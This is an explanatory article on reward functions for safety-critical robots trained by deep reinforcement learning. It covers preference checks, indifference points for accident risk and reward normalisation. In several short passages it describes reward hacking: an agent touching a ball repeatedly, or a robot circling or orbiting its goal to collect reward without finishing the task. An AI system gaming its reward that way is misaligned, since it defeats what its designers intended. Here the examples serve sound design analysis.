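# Reward normalisation and reward design for safety-critical robots trained by deep reinforcement learning

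## How a robot learns from a reward made of several terms

Reinforcement learning is a type of machine learning in which a program learns to act by trial and error. The program tries an action, observes what follows and receives a number, called the reward, that rates the result. Over many attempts, it shifts towards actions that earn more reward. Deep reinforcement learning does this with a neural network, which lets the program work directly from camera images, laser scans or dozens of joint readings. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (Tang, Abbatematteo and colleagues, 2024), a survey of work on real machines, lists three companies (ANYbotics, Swiss-Mile and Boston Dynamics) that report using it to control four-legged robots for jobs that include industrial inspection and last-mile delivery.

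The designer of such a robot writes a reward function, which gives each moment of the robot's behaviour a number, instead of specifying how the robot should move. The learning algorithm then searches for movements that score well. The robot's behaviour near people therefore depends heavily on which terms the reward function includes and how much weight each one has.

### States, actions and returns

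A delivery robot might drive along an aisle it shares with people. Several times a second, its computer reads the state, which includes the robot's position and speed and its distance from anything nearby. Strictly, this is an observation, because sensors never capture the whole state. The policy is the learned rule that maps the state to an action, here a speed and a steering angle. In deep reinforcement learning, the policy is a neural network. During training it usually gives probabilities over actions instead of one fixed choice, so that the robot keeps trying variations.

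An episode is one run from a starting state to an end. A termination is an event, such as a fall or a contact, that ends the episode, so the robot receives no further reward from it. *Variable-Impedance Muscle Coordination under Slow-Rate Control Frequencies and Limited Observation Conditions* (2025) gives a typical example with a one-legged robot. One reward term is 1 for every step in which the torso leans no more than 15 degrees one way or 30 degrees the other and its height stays between 0.9 and 2.1 metres. Once the robot exceeds these limits, the term is 0 and the episode ends.

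The return is the sum of the rewards over an episode. Most algorithms discount it, so that later rewards count for less. In the notation of Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, a book-length overview, slightly adapted:

G = r(0) + γ r(1) + γ² r(2) + ...

Here r(t) is the reward at step t, and γ, the discount factor, lies between 0 and 1. At γ = 0 only the immediate reward matters, and at γ = 1 a late reward counts as much as an early one. Between these values, a reward is worth more the sooner it arrives. With γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 after 15 steps and 0.84 after 17. The discount factor corresponds roughly to a horizon of 1/(1 − γ) steps. In Murphy's example, each step lasts 0.1 seconds, so γ = 0.95 gives a horizon of 2 seconds. The penalty for an accident five seconds ahead then enters the return at about 8% of its nominal value.

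The return adds up the rewards from every control step, so its size also depends on the number of control steps per second. *Network-Co-Designed Dynamic Sparsification for Dependable Distributed Robot Learning over 3GPP Networks* (2026) uses walking robots that act 50 times a second, and multiplies the whole reward by the step length of 0.02 seconds so that returns stay comparable if the control rate changes.

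The robot learns from returns using two more quantities, the value function and the advantage. The value function gives the expected return from a state if the robot keeps following its current policy. The advantage of an action measures how much better or worse it is than what the robot already does. It is the expected return from taking that action and then following the policy, minus the value of the state. For example, if a person steps into the aisle, the expected return might be 6 for braking and 2 for driving on. If the current policy brakes three times in four, the value of the state is 0.75 × 6 + 0.25 × 2 = 5, so braking has an advantage of +1 and driving on has an advantage of −3. Advantages always average to zero when weighted by the policy's probability of choosing each action.

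### How PPO updates the policy

Most of the robots in this section learn through proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which Schulman, Wolski and colleagues introduced at OpenAI in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017). *GPO* (2026), which proposes a refinement of PPO, describes PPO as a standard choice for legged robots because it is stable and simple.

PPO alternates between collecting data and changing the policy. In the first stage, many copies of the robot run the current policy in parallel for a fixed number of steps. The algorithm then estimates the advantage of every action they took, with the help of a second learned function that predicts the value of each state. The building block is the gap between what that function predicted and what one step delivered:

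δ(t) = r(t) + γ V(s(t+1)) − V(s(t))

V is the predicted value and s(t) is the state at step t. A positive δ means the step went better than predicted. The usual estimate of the advantage adds the δ of each later step to the current step's δ, giving less weight to steps further ahead.

In the second stage the algorithm adjusts the network so that actions with a positive advantage become more probable and those with a negative advantage less so. It passes over the same batch of data several times, then collects a new batch with the new policy. The repeated passes carry a danger. The advantages describe the old policy, and after a large change they are no longer a good guide. PPO therefore limits what a large change can gain. Call ρ the probability of an action under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one, and A its advantage. For each action in the batch, PPO maximises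 the smaller of two numbers:

ρA and clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A

The clip function holds ρ between 1 − ε and 1 + ε, and ε is typically 0.2. If the old policy chose an action with probability 0.50 and its advantage is positive, the objective rises until the probability reaches 0.60 and is flat from there on. If the advantage is negative, there is nothing more to gain below 0.40. Taking the smaller number means that a change in the wrong direction still counts in full. (For continuous actions such as a steering angle, probability densities take the place of probabilities.)

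Schulman and colleagues tested the clipping on seven simulated robot tasks and scaled the scores so that a random policy got 0 and the best result got 1. With ε = 0.2, the average score was 0.82. With no clipping or other restraint, it was −0.39, because the policy ended up far worse than random on one task.

Standard PPO receives the reward at each step as a single number, not as separate terms, so a low reward has the same effect whether it came from contact with a person or from heavy use of the motors.

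### The reward as a weighted sum

That one number is nearly always a sum:

r = w1 r1 + w2 r2 + ... + wK rK

Each of r1 to rK is a reward term, which measures one thing about the step, such as progress or energy use. Each of w1 to wK is the weight of that term, positive for what the designer wants more of and negative for a penalty. *CARO* (2026), on four-legged walking, uses fourteen terms, of which three carry positive weights and eleven negative ones. Eight of them give the flavour:

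| Term | What it measures | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Linear-velocity tracking | closeness to the commanded velocity | 1.0 |
| Yaw-rate tracking | closeness to the commanded turning rate | 0.5 |
| Vertical velocity | squared up-and-down speed of the body | −2.0 |
| Torque | sum of squared joint torques | −0.00001 |
| Joint acceleration | squared joint accelerations | −0.00000025 |
| Action rate | squared change from the last action | −0.01 |
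| Collision | number of body parts in unwanted contact | −1.0 |
| Joint position limit | how far joints pass their limits | −10.0 |

Only the first two of these terms describe the task. Each is an exponential that equals 1 when the robot moves exactly as commanded and falls towards 0 as the error grows. The other six restrict how the robot performs the task. A policy trained on velocity tracking alone may well reach the commanded speed by slamming the robot's joints against their stops, since the reward doesn't penalise that.

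Designers penalise torque, the twisting force at a joint, because high torque uses energy and heats the motors. Jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes, wears out gears and shakes the load, and designers often limit it indirectly by penalising abrupt commands. *Shape Your Body* (2026), for example, has 19 penalties, including one on the change between successive actions and another on the change of that change. *FT-WBC* (2026), on legged robots that also handle objects, gives the purpose of each term next to its formula. The purposes are similar and include reducing torque, smoothing actions, steadying the body and reducing collisions.

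"Collision" means different things in these tables. In *Shape Your Body* it means the robot touching itself. *Learning Fault-Tolerant Locomotion with Adaptive Gait Timing* (2026) uses a penalty of 0.5 for each shank that hits the terrain and a termination penalty of 1 when the robot's base hits it. Terms like these protect the machine and its gait. A standard walking reward has no term for contact with a person, so a robot that works among people needs one added.

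The weights in the table differ by a factor of forty million, largely because squared accelerations are very large and tracking scores never exceed 1. A weight alone is therefore a poor guide to how much a term matters, so designers normalise the terms, which means rescaling them to a common size. Much of the rest of reward design is done by hand. Tang and colleagues observe that many real-world successes, especially in walking and navigation, depend on rewards that took heavy engineering effort.

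### The reward and the intended goal

The reward only approximates the intended goal, which is what the designers and the people affected by the robot want it to do. In *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning*, Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez (2024) include agreement between the two in their definition of safety, because a better algorithm does not help if the objective given to the robot differs from the true one. They trace this concern to the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who wrote that we had better be sure "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire".

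Reward shaping adds reward that speeds up learning but does not measure the outcome itself. Such additions can look harmless yet lead a program to collect reward without achieving the intended outcome. Murphy gives the example of a soccer-playing program that gets a small reward for touching the ball. It might learn to touch the ball over and over instead of trying to win.

Reward hacking is behaviour that earns high reward while failing the intended goal. An algorithm that works perfectly will still produce it if the reward is flawed, whether the flaw is in the reward's terms, their weights or the sensors it relies on.

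### What changes when the robot is physical

Much of deep reinforcement learning was developed on video games and simulated control, and *How to Train Your Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) notes that this work does not connect with the constraints of learning in real environments. The most obvious constraint is that a simulator can be reset after a collision, but harm to a person, such as a broken hip, cannot be undone.

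Accidents are also rare in the data, and they become rarer as the policy improves. If a robot touches a person on one trip in 10,000, a batch of 500 trips has roughly a 5% chance of containing any contact. Every update then has plenty of evidence about speed and energy, but most have no direct evidence about contact, which matters most.

Tang and colleagues list sensor inaccuracies, unexpected obstacles and people's movements among the things that often degrade performance outside the laboratory. Sensor errors can also make the reward inaccurate. A simulator can supply the robot's exact velocity and the force of every contact, but on hardware both are estimates, and a light touch may not register.

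Most training still happens in simulation, because trial and error in the physical world is often slow or unsafe. Most of the more mature systems in the survey by Tang and colleagues learned in a simulator and then ran on the real robot with no further training. To prepare the robot for differences between the simulator and the real world, engineers randomly vary the simulated dynamics and add noise to the simulated sensors. This works particularly well for walking and navigation, where the physics is comparatively easy to simulate.

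People are harder to simulate. Tang and colleagues find fewer successes in human-robot interaction than in walking or manipulation, and attribute much of the gap to the difficulty of collecting realistic experience with humans. Some researchers learn a model of human movement from recordings, a few train robots among real people, and others write simple rules for simulated pedestrians by hand. With hand-written rules, the robot practises avoiding contact only with pedestrians who move as the rules specify.

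### The delivery robot in numbers

The delivery robot has to travel 20 metres along the aisle at 1 metre per second. With steps of 0.1 seconds, the trip takes 200 steps. Its reward has three terms:

r = progress − 0.02 × moving − C × contact

Progress is the distance covered in the step, in metres, so it adds 0.1 per step at full speed. Moving is 1 in any step in which the robot moves and 0 otherwise, and is a crude measure of energy use. Contact is 1 if the robot touches a person, which also ends the episode. The weight C is a positive number that the designer has yet to choose.

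A designer could instead reward the robot only on arrival. This reward would be sparse, meaning zero at almost every step, and the robot would have nothing to learn from until it reached the end of the aisle by luck. Sparse rewards can still work. Tang and colleagues describe collision-avoidance policies trained with only a reward for reaching the goal and penalties for collisions. One of these policies steered a ground robot with less than $1,000 worth of sensors through pedestrian traffic. But dense rewards, such as the progress term here, make exploration easier by giving some signal at nearly every step.

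Without discounting, a completed trip, a trip that ends in contact at the halfway point and a robot that never moves earn the following returns:

| Outcome | Moving steps | Progress | Energy | Contact | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completed trip | 200 | +20 | −4 | 0 | 16 |
| Contact halfway | 100 | +10 | −2 | −C | 8 − C |
| Standing still | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

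## State the safety goal and check the reward on paper before training

The delivery robot's reward still lacks a value for C, the penalty for touching a person. It is better to state the safety goal before choosing C, then work out by hand whether the reward function is consistent with that goal. The arithmetic takes minutes and needs no trained policy. If a designer instead picked a number that looks large, such as 50, and started training, that choice would fix how much risk to people the robot may trade for deliveries, without anyone having written down how much is acceptable.

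### Outcomes, people and an accident rate

Shi and Knox (2026), in *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions*, begin with a plain description of the task. The designer lists the task's objectives and keeps asking why each one matters until the answers are fundamental. In their driving example, avoiding traffic and avoiding construction both reduce to saving time, while driving safely becomes avoiding collisions. For the delivery robot, the first list might include "keep a metre away from people", which matters because people can be hurt and because they can be frightened. The reward so far covers only injury, and it doesn't distinguish a brushed sleeve from a broken hip.

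Each outcome then needs a measurement. Shi and Knox use peak acceleration or jerk as a stand-in for collisions. That may suit a car, but a heavy robot can knock over a frail person while barely slowing down. They also suggest remedies for stand-ins that fail:

- If nothing measures an objective, the designer splits it into more concrete parts.
- If a measurement is unavailable during training, one of its causes can replace it. The speed and force of a contact, for example, can stand in for a broken hip.
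- If a policy could game one measurement, the designer adds others, so that gaming all of them at once would take something close to the intended behaviour.

Listing the people affected matters as much as listing the outcomes. *Reward (Mis)design for autonomous driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2023) includes passengers, pedestrians, cyclists, residents, manufacturers and regulators among the people with a stake in how a car drives. For the robot in the aisle, they would be the staff who work there, visitors, the person waiting for the parcel and the robot's owner. The people most exposed to contact may gain little from a faster delivery, so the owner shouldn't set the acceptable risk alone.

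The acceptable risk has to be stated as a number, with a definition of what counts as an accident. If the agreed limit is one contact with a person per 100,000 trips, a single robot making 50 trips a day would touch someone about once every five and a half years on average. A fleet of 100 would do so every 20 days, so the limit should be set with the fleet size in mind. Designers get little help from existing standards. Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner (2024), in *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, looked at two safety standards for road vehicles and found no definition of safety that a designer could turn into a reward function.

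### Ranking a few imagined trips

A preference check compares the returns of two trajectories when people would agree on which is better. If the worse trajectory has the higher return, the reward function has a flaw, and a serious one if people strongly prefer the other trajectory.

For the delivery robot, the obvious pair to compare is standing still, which returns 0, and touching a person halfway, which returns 8 − C. Standing still scores higher only if C exceeds 8. If the contact happens just before the destination, the robot has already collected almost 16, so C has to be about 16 to cover every case.

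These returns are undiscounted. Knox and colleagues also leave out discounting, because they regard it as an aid to learning and not as part of the task. But the policy learns from discounted returns, so both versions are worth calculating. With γ = 0.99, the penalty at step 100 shrinks to 37% of its undiscounted value while the reward for early progress keeps most of its value, and the halfway threshold rises from 8 to nearly 14.

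Some accident-free trips are worth checking too. The robot's progress term counts distance covered, so a robot that drives in circles for 400 steps earns 40 − 8 = 32, twice the return of a proper delivery. Abouelazm and colleagues find the same fault in published driving rewards, where a car can earn progress reward while moving away from its goal. They recommend measuring distance along the route to the destination. With that change, circling earns no progress reward and the returns for the three original outcomes stay the same.

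Even with the corrected term, a robot that always abandons its parcel halfway earns 8 per trip, the same average as a robot that completes half its trips and declines the rest. Knox and colleagues illustrate this problem with a ride service, and say they would much rather have one that cancels half the time than one that always drops them off halfway.

### The indifference point

Ranking certain outcomes leaves open how much risk the reward function allows. To find out, the designer compares standing still with a gamble between success and an accident. The gamble is exactly as good as standing still when

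G(idle) = p G(success) + (1 − p) G(crash)

Here p is the probability of success. The indifference point, as an accident probability, is 1 − p:

1 − p = (G(success) − G(idle)) / (G(success) − G(crash))

For the delivery robot, this is 16 / (16 − (8 − C)) = 16 / (8 + C). If contacts are rarer than this, setting off has a higher expected return than standing still.

| Penalty C | Contact rate at which setting off and standing still score the same |
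|---|---|
| 8 | every trip |
| 50 | 28% of trips |
| 152 | 1 trip in 10 |
| 1,592 | 1 trip in 100 |
| 15,992 | 1 trip in 1,000 |
| 1,599,992 | 1 trip in 100,000 |

A penalty of 50 looks severe beside a progress reward of 0.1 per step, yet with C = 50 the robot is still better off driving if more than a quarter of its trips end in contact. The agreed goal of one contact in 100,000 trips needs a C of about 1.6 million. (Penalties of that size cause numerical trouble in training, which is a matter for the choice of normalisation.)

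The indifference point is the highest accident rate at which the reward function still favours driving over staying put. It is therefore a test of the specification, which a reward function can fail before any training. It does not predict how often the trained robot will touch people. This robot loses no reward by pausing for a pedestrian, apart from discounting, so a good policy might pause every time even at C = 50.

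### What Knox and colleagues found in driving research

Knox and colleagues applied these tests to 19 papers on reinforcement learning for autonomous driving, published between 2017 and 2020. The set included every such paper they found at a top robotics or machine-learning venue. They studied ten in detail, mostly by writing to the researchers for missing information, and developed eight checks. Failing any of the first five reveals a fault in the reward function, while failing one of the last three is a warning.

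| Check | Sign of failure | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe reward shaping | Reward for a way of driving instead of an outcome | 13 of 19 clearly used shaping |
| Preference order | A worse trajectory gets the higher return | 7 of 9 scored a crash above staying parked |
| Indifference point | More risk allowed than people accept | All 9 looser than a drunk 16–17-year-old's estimated crash rate |
| Learnable loophole | The trained policy repeats unwanted behaviour that earns reward | No catastrophic case, one milder one |
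| Missing attribute | No term for an outcome that matters | All 10 |
| Redundant attribute | Two terms measure the same outcome | No count given |
| Trial-and-error design | Terms or weights adjusted until the trained behaviour looks right | All 8 whose designers described their process |
| Incomplete description | Reward, discount, step length or episode endings unstated | 9 of 10 |

The shaping terms encouraged the car to stay near the centre of the lane, avoid changing lanes and steer straight. Each behaviour is usually sensible but sometimes dangerous. For example, a penalty for changing lanes discourages a car from moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving erratically. Knox and colleagues admit that identifying shaping is partly subjective, and they consider two further papers arguable cases. But none of the eight shaped rewards they studied in detail came with a separate statement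 of the true reward, so a reader couldn't tell which terms measured success and which were hints.

For its preference check, *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) compares a car that stays parked with one that drives well until it crashes halfway. An appendix to the preprint gives the arithmetic for each paper. The reward published with CARLA, a driving simulator that several of the other papers also used, adds 1 per metre travelled and subtracts 0.00002 times the collision damage, which is measured from 0 to 1. On a 1 km route the parked car gets 0, the crashing car 501 and the successful car 1,003. The crashing car scores lower than the successful one almost entirely because it stops making progress.

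Completing the trip still scores highest, so this reward doesn't teach a competent car to crash, but it gives a car that can't finish the trip no reason to stay parked. One of the seven rewards that failed was for a racing video game, where this flaw hardly matters.

Knox and colleagues worked out indifference points for the two rewards that passed the preference check. One, for crossing intersections, gave −0.01 per time step, −10 for a collision and +1 for getting across. A successful crossing returned 0.8, waiting out the 20-second limit returned −1 and a crash halfway returned −10.1. Attempting the crossing and waiting therefore had equal expected returns at a success probability of p = (−1 + 10.1) / (0.8 + 10.1) = 0.835, so the reward favoured attempting the crossing unless more than 16.5% of attempts ended in a crash. The time limit strongly affects this threshold because each time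 step spent waiting lowers the return. The intersection study used a 60-second limit for crossings with a blocked view. Waiting would then return −3, and with the other figures unchanged the tolerated crash rate would rise to 35%.

The other reward, for driving through crowds, tolerated a crash on 3.8% of 40-metre trips. (The appendix prints a crash return of −515.71, but the reward's own formula gives about −2,342, which is the value that matches the 3.8%.)

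To compare these rewards with human drivers, Knox and colleagues converted each indifference point into distance per collision:

(p / (1 − p) + 0.5) × route length

The half accounts for the trip with the crash, which covers half the route. The result was 0.11 km per collision for the intersection reward and 1.02 km for the crowd reward. They compared these figures with police-reported collision rates for US drivers, and estimated the rate for drunk 16–17-year-olds by multiplying the sober risk by 37. Even under the stricter reward, the one for crowds, a car that crashed 2,000 times as often as those drunk teenagers would be acceptable. The comparison is rough, since drivers don't report every bump to the police and the routes were partly guesswork, but such errors are unlikely to account for a factor of 2,000.

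### Later rewards and newer tests

These papers are at least six years old, and their rewards served research in simulators more than cars on roads. The 2024 review by Abouelazm and colleagues covers several of the same papers and newer ones up to 2023, and finds similar weaknesses. Many rewards applied one fixed collision penalty, whether the car scraped a post at low speed or hit a pedestrian at high speed. Most added up safety, progress and comfort without weights. The reviewers found no general method for validating a reward function except the eight checks, which they consider hard to apply. That criticism is fair for the loophole check, because nobody can examine every behaviour a driving reward might encourage, but much less so for the preference check and the indifference point, which need only two or three trajectories.

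Abouelazm, Michel and colleagues (2025) directly addressed the choice between crashing and waiting in *Balancing Progress and Safety*. They scaled each driving objective to between 0 and 1 and arranged the objectives in levels of priority. They made the collision penalty grow with speed and added a penalty for risky proximity. They also removed the penalty for running out of time, so that a car could wait at an intersection without being penalised. In simulated intersections without traffic lights, their reward reduced collision rates by 21% on average compared with baseline rewards. However, they tuned the weight on collisions and other episode endings empirically instead of deriving it from an acceptable accident rate.

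They also argue that reweighting alone can't fully solve the problem, because a penalty that arrives only on impact gives no warning of the risk leading up to it. A large enough penalty ranks the trajectories correctly on paper, but the algorithm may still struggle to find the safe one during training.

Other researchers have turned the preference check into a score. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, call theirs the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient. A person ranks a set of trajectories, the reward function's returns rank the same set, and the coefficient compares the two rankings pair by pair. If there are no ties, it is

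(pairs in agreement − pairs in disagreement) / all pairs

The score runs from −1 for opposite rankings to 1 for identical ones. In their example, a successful drive returns 10, a parked car 0 and a crash −50. A gamble with a 90% chance of success and a 10% chance of a crash has an expected return of 4, so the reward ranks it above staying parked. Most people would rather stay parked. The two rankings agree on the other five of the six pairs, so the score is (5 − 1) / 6 = 0.67.

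The score depends heavily on which trajectories are compared. With C = 50, the delivery robot's reward ranks a completed trip above standing still and standing still above a contact, which gives a perfect score of 1. Adding a gamble in which one trip in ten ends in contact lowers the score to 0.67, because the gamble's expected return is 0.9 × 16 + 0.1 × (−42) = 10.2, well above the 0 for standing still. A high score is therefore weak evidence of safety unless the set includes gambles close to the acceptable accident rate. The score also weights all pairs equally, so misranking a contact lowers it no more than misranking two slightly different routes.

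Evidence that the score helps designers comes from small studies. Muslimani and colleagues asked 11 practitioners to choose between pairs of reward functions for a character that looks for food and water on a 4 × 4 grid. Without the score, 65% of their choices were the reward function that trained better policies, compared with 93% when they had the score. *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (Muslimani, Du and colleagues, 2026) reports a study in which another 11 practitioners tuned the eight reward weights of Lunar Lander, a simulated landing task. Policies trained on the final weights landed on the pad in 63% of attempts for the six people who saw the score and 20% for the five who didn't. The standard errors were 18 and 20 percentage points, so the size of the benefit is very uncertain.

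The score also needs enough human judgements. On the grid, 12 ranked trajectories, which make 66 pairs, gave scores close to those from 1,200. But *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (2025), on a racing game, found that the coefficient predicted which rewards would succeed only with a large enough set of preferences. The 10 preferences collected per round in its experiments were probably too few. None of these tasks involved people whom the policy could hurt.

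Shi and Knox use preferences to find the reward weights. They invent pairs of trajectories and ask which one the designer prefers, choosing each question so that the answer rules out about half of the remaining weights. For the delivery robot, a question might be whether 1,000 completed deliveries and one contact are better than no deliveries at all. If the answer is no, C must be greater than about 16,000. Asking the same about a million deliveries might then give an upper limit. The method never asks a question that earlier answers have already settled, so the answers can never conflict and a careless one would go unnoticed. This is a concern when the questions are about rare injuries. The method has mathematical guarantees on the number of questions, but Shi and Knox do not report training a robot with it.

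### The robot that learns to stand still

A serious objection to a penalty of 1.6 million is that the robot drives badly early in training. If it touches someone on one trip in ten, the average return for setting off is about −160,000, against 0 for standing still. The robot will therefore learn to stand still and won't get the practice it needs to become safe. In their 2025 reward, Abouelazm and colleagues avoided giving progress the lowest weight because of a related worry that the car might learn to remain stationary.

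Knox and colleagues reply that a lenient penalty confuses the task with the training method. A penalty mild enough to keep a bad driver moving becomes too mild once the driver improves, and the definition of the task shouldn't depend on the current policy's skill. They propose starting from a reasonably good policy, or writing down the true penalty and working up to it during training. With a contact penalty of C = 100, a delivery robot that touches someone on one trip in ten still averages a return of about 5, so it keeps driving and learning. Once contacts fall to one trip in 1,000, the designer can raise C to 10,000, which removes the leniency by the end of training and still leaves an average return of about 6.

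The reply is convincing about what the reward should specify, but its training recipe was only a proposal, and Knox and colleagues listed a practical demonstration as future work. The final stage looks hardest. At C = 1.6 million, moving earns more reward than standing still only if contacts are already rarer than one in 100,000 trips, and simulated pedestrians would have to be realistic enough to measure that rate reliably. Some designers avoid the problem by making the limit on contacts a constraint instead of part of the reward. If the robot can't get below the agreed accident rate, it should stand still.

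### Putting a price on injury

Any finite C sets an exchange rate between injuries and deliveries. Many people find such a rate repugnant, and it is also hard to choose well because the terms of a reward come in different units. Knox and colleagues suggest converting everything to money, using what people would pay for each outcome. Governments already have such a figure for deaths. The US Department of Transportation's "value of a statistical life" was $11.6 million in 2020. It applies to small changes in risk. If 100,000 people would each pay $116 to remove a 1 in 100,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $11.6 million to prevent one expected death.

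The conversion clarifies what a choice of C implies. If a completed delivery is worth $2, tolerating one contact in 100,000 trips values a contact at about $200,000, which might be more than enough for a brushed sleeve but is far too little for a death.

At the government's figure and $2 per delivery, 5.8 million deliveries are worth one life. A fleet of 100 robots making 50 trips a day each would reach that number in a little over three years, so a reward built on these prices would favour running the fleet as long as it caused less than one death every three years. Few workplaces would accept that. The calculation also adds up gains and losses without considering that the owner collects the gains while a person in the aisle bears the loss.

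An acceptable accident rate still implies a trade-off between harm and the robot's other goals, but it puts the decision in terms that staff, visitors and regulators can argue about. Different harms can also have different rates, for example one light touch in 10,000 trips but one injury in 10 million. Each kind of harm then needs its own reward term and penalty, and the designer has to make sure that two terms don't count the same injury. The 2024 review by Abouelazm and colleagues suggests speed at impact as a practical measure of severity, because actual damage is extremely difficult to calculate outside a simulator.

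## Put the reward terms on a common scale

Once each kind of harm has its own reward term, the reward function adds up metres, newtons, joint torques and contact counts. The weights then have to both convert the units and reflect how much each outcome matters. In *Bridging the Gap*, Sabatini, Li and Hutter (2026) trained a simulated humanoid to walk with weights from −200 to −0.000000125, so learning doesn't require a common scale. A common scale mainly helps people read and check the weights.

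Fixed per-term normalisation separates the two jobs. Before training, the designer picks a scaling function f for each raw measurement x and then weights the results:

r = w1 f1(x1) + w2 f2(x2) + ... + wK fK(xK)

The functions usually stay fixed throughout training. Scaling by statistics gathered during training is a different technique. *Scalable Multi-Objective Robot Reinforcement Learning through Gradient Conflict Resolution* (2025) points out that standardising each reward component separately would remove the components' relative scale.

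Five methods are common:

| Method | Formula | Typical use | Information lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Division by a known range | x / m | Torques, speeds, counts of joints | The unit and the terms' original proportions |
| Clipping | min(max(x, a), b) | Faulty sensor readings | All differences below a or above b |
| Gaussian kernel | exp(−e²/σ²) | Following a commanded speed or pose | The error's direction and most differences between large errors |
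| Tanh squashing | tanh(x / s) | Outputs of a learned reward model | Most differences between values well above s |
| Division by the sum of weights | Σwx / Σw | Scores made of several costs | The overall size of the weights |

### Changes that keep the best policy the same

Multiplying the whole reward by one positive number changes no preference. If every reward is ten times larger, every expected return is ten times larger too, and the ranking of policies stays the same. So does the indifference point, the accident rate at which setting off and standing still score equally, because the factor cancels. (Training may still go differently, since learning algorithms are sensitive to the size of rewards.)

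Multiplying reward terms by different numbers changes their weights. Dividing a term by its range m and multiplying it by a weight w is therefore the same as giving the raw term a weight of w/m. In *PPMC RL Training Algorithm*, Blum and Yoshida (2020) divide a simulated rover's torque penalty by 500 and its turning penalty by 18, and multiply its speed towards the goal by 12.5. These constants are weights, which they adjusted to get the behaviour they wanted. If the torque penalty measures a single motor, which the rover limits to 200 newton-metres, dividing by 500 is the same as using a range of 200 and a weight of 0.4. Stating the range and weight separately makes the choice easier to question, because the reader can see both the motor's limit and how much importance the designer gives to torque.

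Adding a constant to every step looks harmless but often isn't. A constant b raises the undiscounted return by b times the number of steps. If all episodes have the same length, this changes nothing. If some episodes end early, a positive constant favours long episodes and a negative one favours short ones. Suppose that the delivery robot's episode ends on arrival, on contact with a person or after 600 steps, and that the contact penalty C is 50:

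| Outcome | Steps | Original return | With +0.1 per step | With −0.1 per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completed trip | 200 | 16 | 36 | −4 |
| Contact halfway | 100 | −42 | −32 | −52 |
| Standing still | 600 | 0 | 60 | −60 |

The positive constant gives standing still the highest return of the three outcomes. With the negative constant, touching a person yields a higher return than standing still, because contact ends the episode and stops the negative rewards. Discounting reduces these effects but does not remove them.

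Ordinary rescaling can add a constant to the reward. The min–max formula (x − min) / (max − min) turns a penalty that runs from −1 to 0 into a reward that runs from 0 to 1, which adds 1 to every step. *Reinforced Imitation in Heterogeneous Action Space* (Żołna, Rostamzadeh and colleagues, 2019) describes the same problem in navigation tasks where a program earns extra reward for resembling an expert. The extra reward was always positive, so the program might walk around the goal without ever reaching it. In the paper's experiments, training with the raw extra reward was very unstable and usually failed. Subtracting either a constant or the batch average fixed this. Even potential-based shaping, a form of added reward designed to leave the best policy unchanged, needs care when episodes can end early.

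### Division by a known range

Dividing a term by its range is the mildest method because anyone who knows the range can undo it. It suits quantities with a real maximum, such as motor torque or the number of legs in the wrong position. *Not Only Rewards But Also Constraints* (2023) uses it for the limits on a legged robot's behaviour, where each joint outside its desired torque range adds 1 divided by the number of joints. On a robot with 12 joints, one joint outside its range adds 0.083 and all 12 add 1. The division loses no information, but the yes-or-no count of joints does, because a joint slightly outside its range adds as much as one far outside it.

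The designer has to know the range in advance. *TOPReward* (2026) derives a robot's progress score from a model's log-probabilities, which have no lower limit, and uses the lowest and highest values within each episode as the range. The scores in any episode where they vary then run from about 0 to 1, even if the robot barely started the task. The range is also unknown until the episode is over. *TOPReward* therefore uses these scores for plots and evaluation, not as the raw reward during learning.

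The delivery robot shows how division goes wrong even with the correct ranges. Its progress is at most 0.1 metres per step, and its moving and contact terms are at most 1. Dividing each term by its maximum and weighting all three equally gives

r = progress / 0.1 − moving − contact

At full speed, the robot now gains 1 for progress and loses 1 for energy at each step, so a completed trip is worth 0, the same as standing still. Any chance of contact makes the trip worse than not setting off. Driving slowly is even worse, because the energy penalty stays at 1 while the progress reward falls.

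In the original reward, energy cost 0.02 per step against 0.1 for progress, a ratio of 0.2. A designer who notices the problem might restore that ratio and leave contact alone:

| Version | Progress weight | Energy weight | Contact weight | Completed trip | Contact halfway | Standing still |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, unscaled | 1 | 0.02 | 50 | 16 | −42 | 0 |
| Scaled, equal weights | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
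| Scaled, energy ratio restored | 1 | 0.2 | 1 | 160 | 79 | 0 |
| Scaled, contact restored too | 1 | 0.2 | 500 | 160 | −420 | 0 |

In the third version, a trip that ends in contact halfway scores 79 points more than standing still, so no accident rate is high enough to make the robot stay put. In the original units, the contact penalty has fallen from 50 to 0.1. A casual review would probably miss this problem because the terms share a scale and the robot has a good reason to deliver parcels.

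This happens because the robot receives the progress reward on 200 steps, while contact happens once. Two terms with the same maximum per step can therefore have very different totals over a trip. To restore the original preferences, the designer multiplies each original weight by the range of its term, giving 0.1, 0.02 and 50, and then multiplies all three by the same convenient number. Multiplying by 10 gives the last row, where the returns are ten times the original returns and the indifference point is still 28%.

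The weights can therefore be far from 1 even on a common scale. For the goal of one contact in 100,000 trips, the contact weight in the rescaled reward would be about 16 million. Normalisation makes this weight easier to interpret but doesn't make it smaller.

### Division by the sum of weights

Dividing by the sum of the weights keeps a score within a fixed range while someone adjusts the weights. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SUN*, use it for robot arms that carry out tasks in several stages, such as opening a drawer. Each stage has several costs c, and the progress score is

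S = 1 − Σwc / Σw

An AI model adjusts the weights between training runs. Tripling all of them leaves S unchanged, so the model can change the relative importance of the reward terms but can't inflate S by scaling up every weight.

The disadvantage is that each cost's share depends on all the other weights. If two costs each have a weight of 1, each makes up half of the sum. Raising the second weight to 3 cuts the first cost's share to a quarter, even though its own weight is still 1. The full reward of Wang and colleagues also has parts outside the score, including a penalty for declaring a task complete when it isn't, so changing one weight inside the score changes how much each cost matters relative to that penalty.

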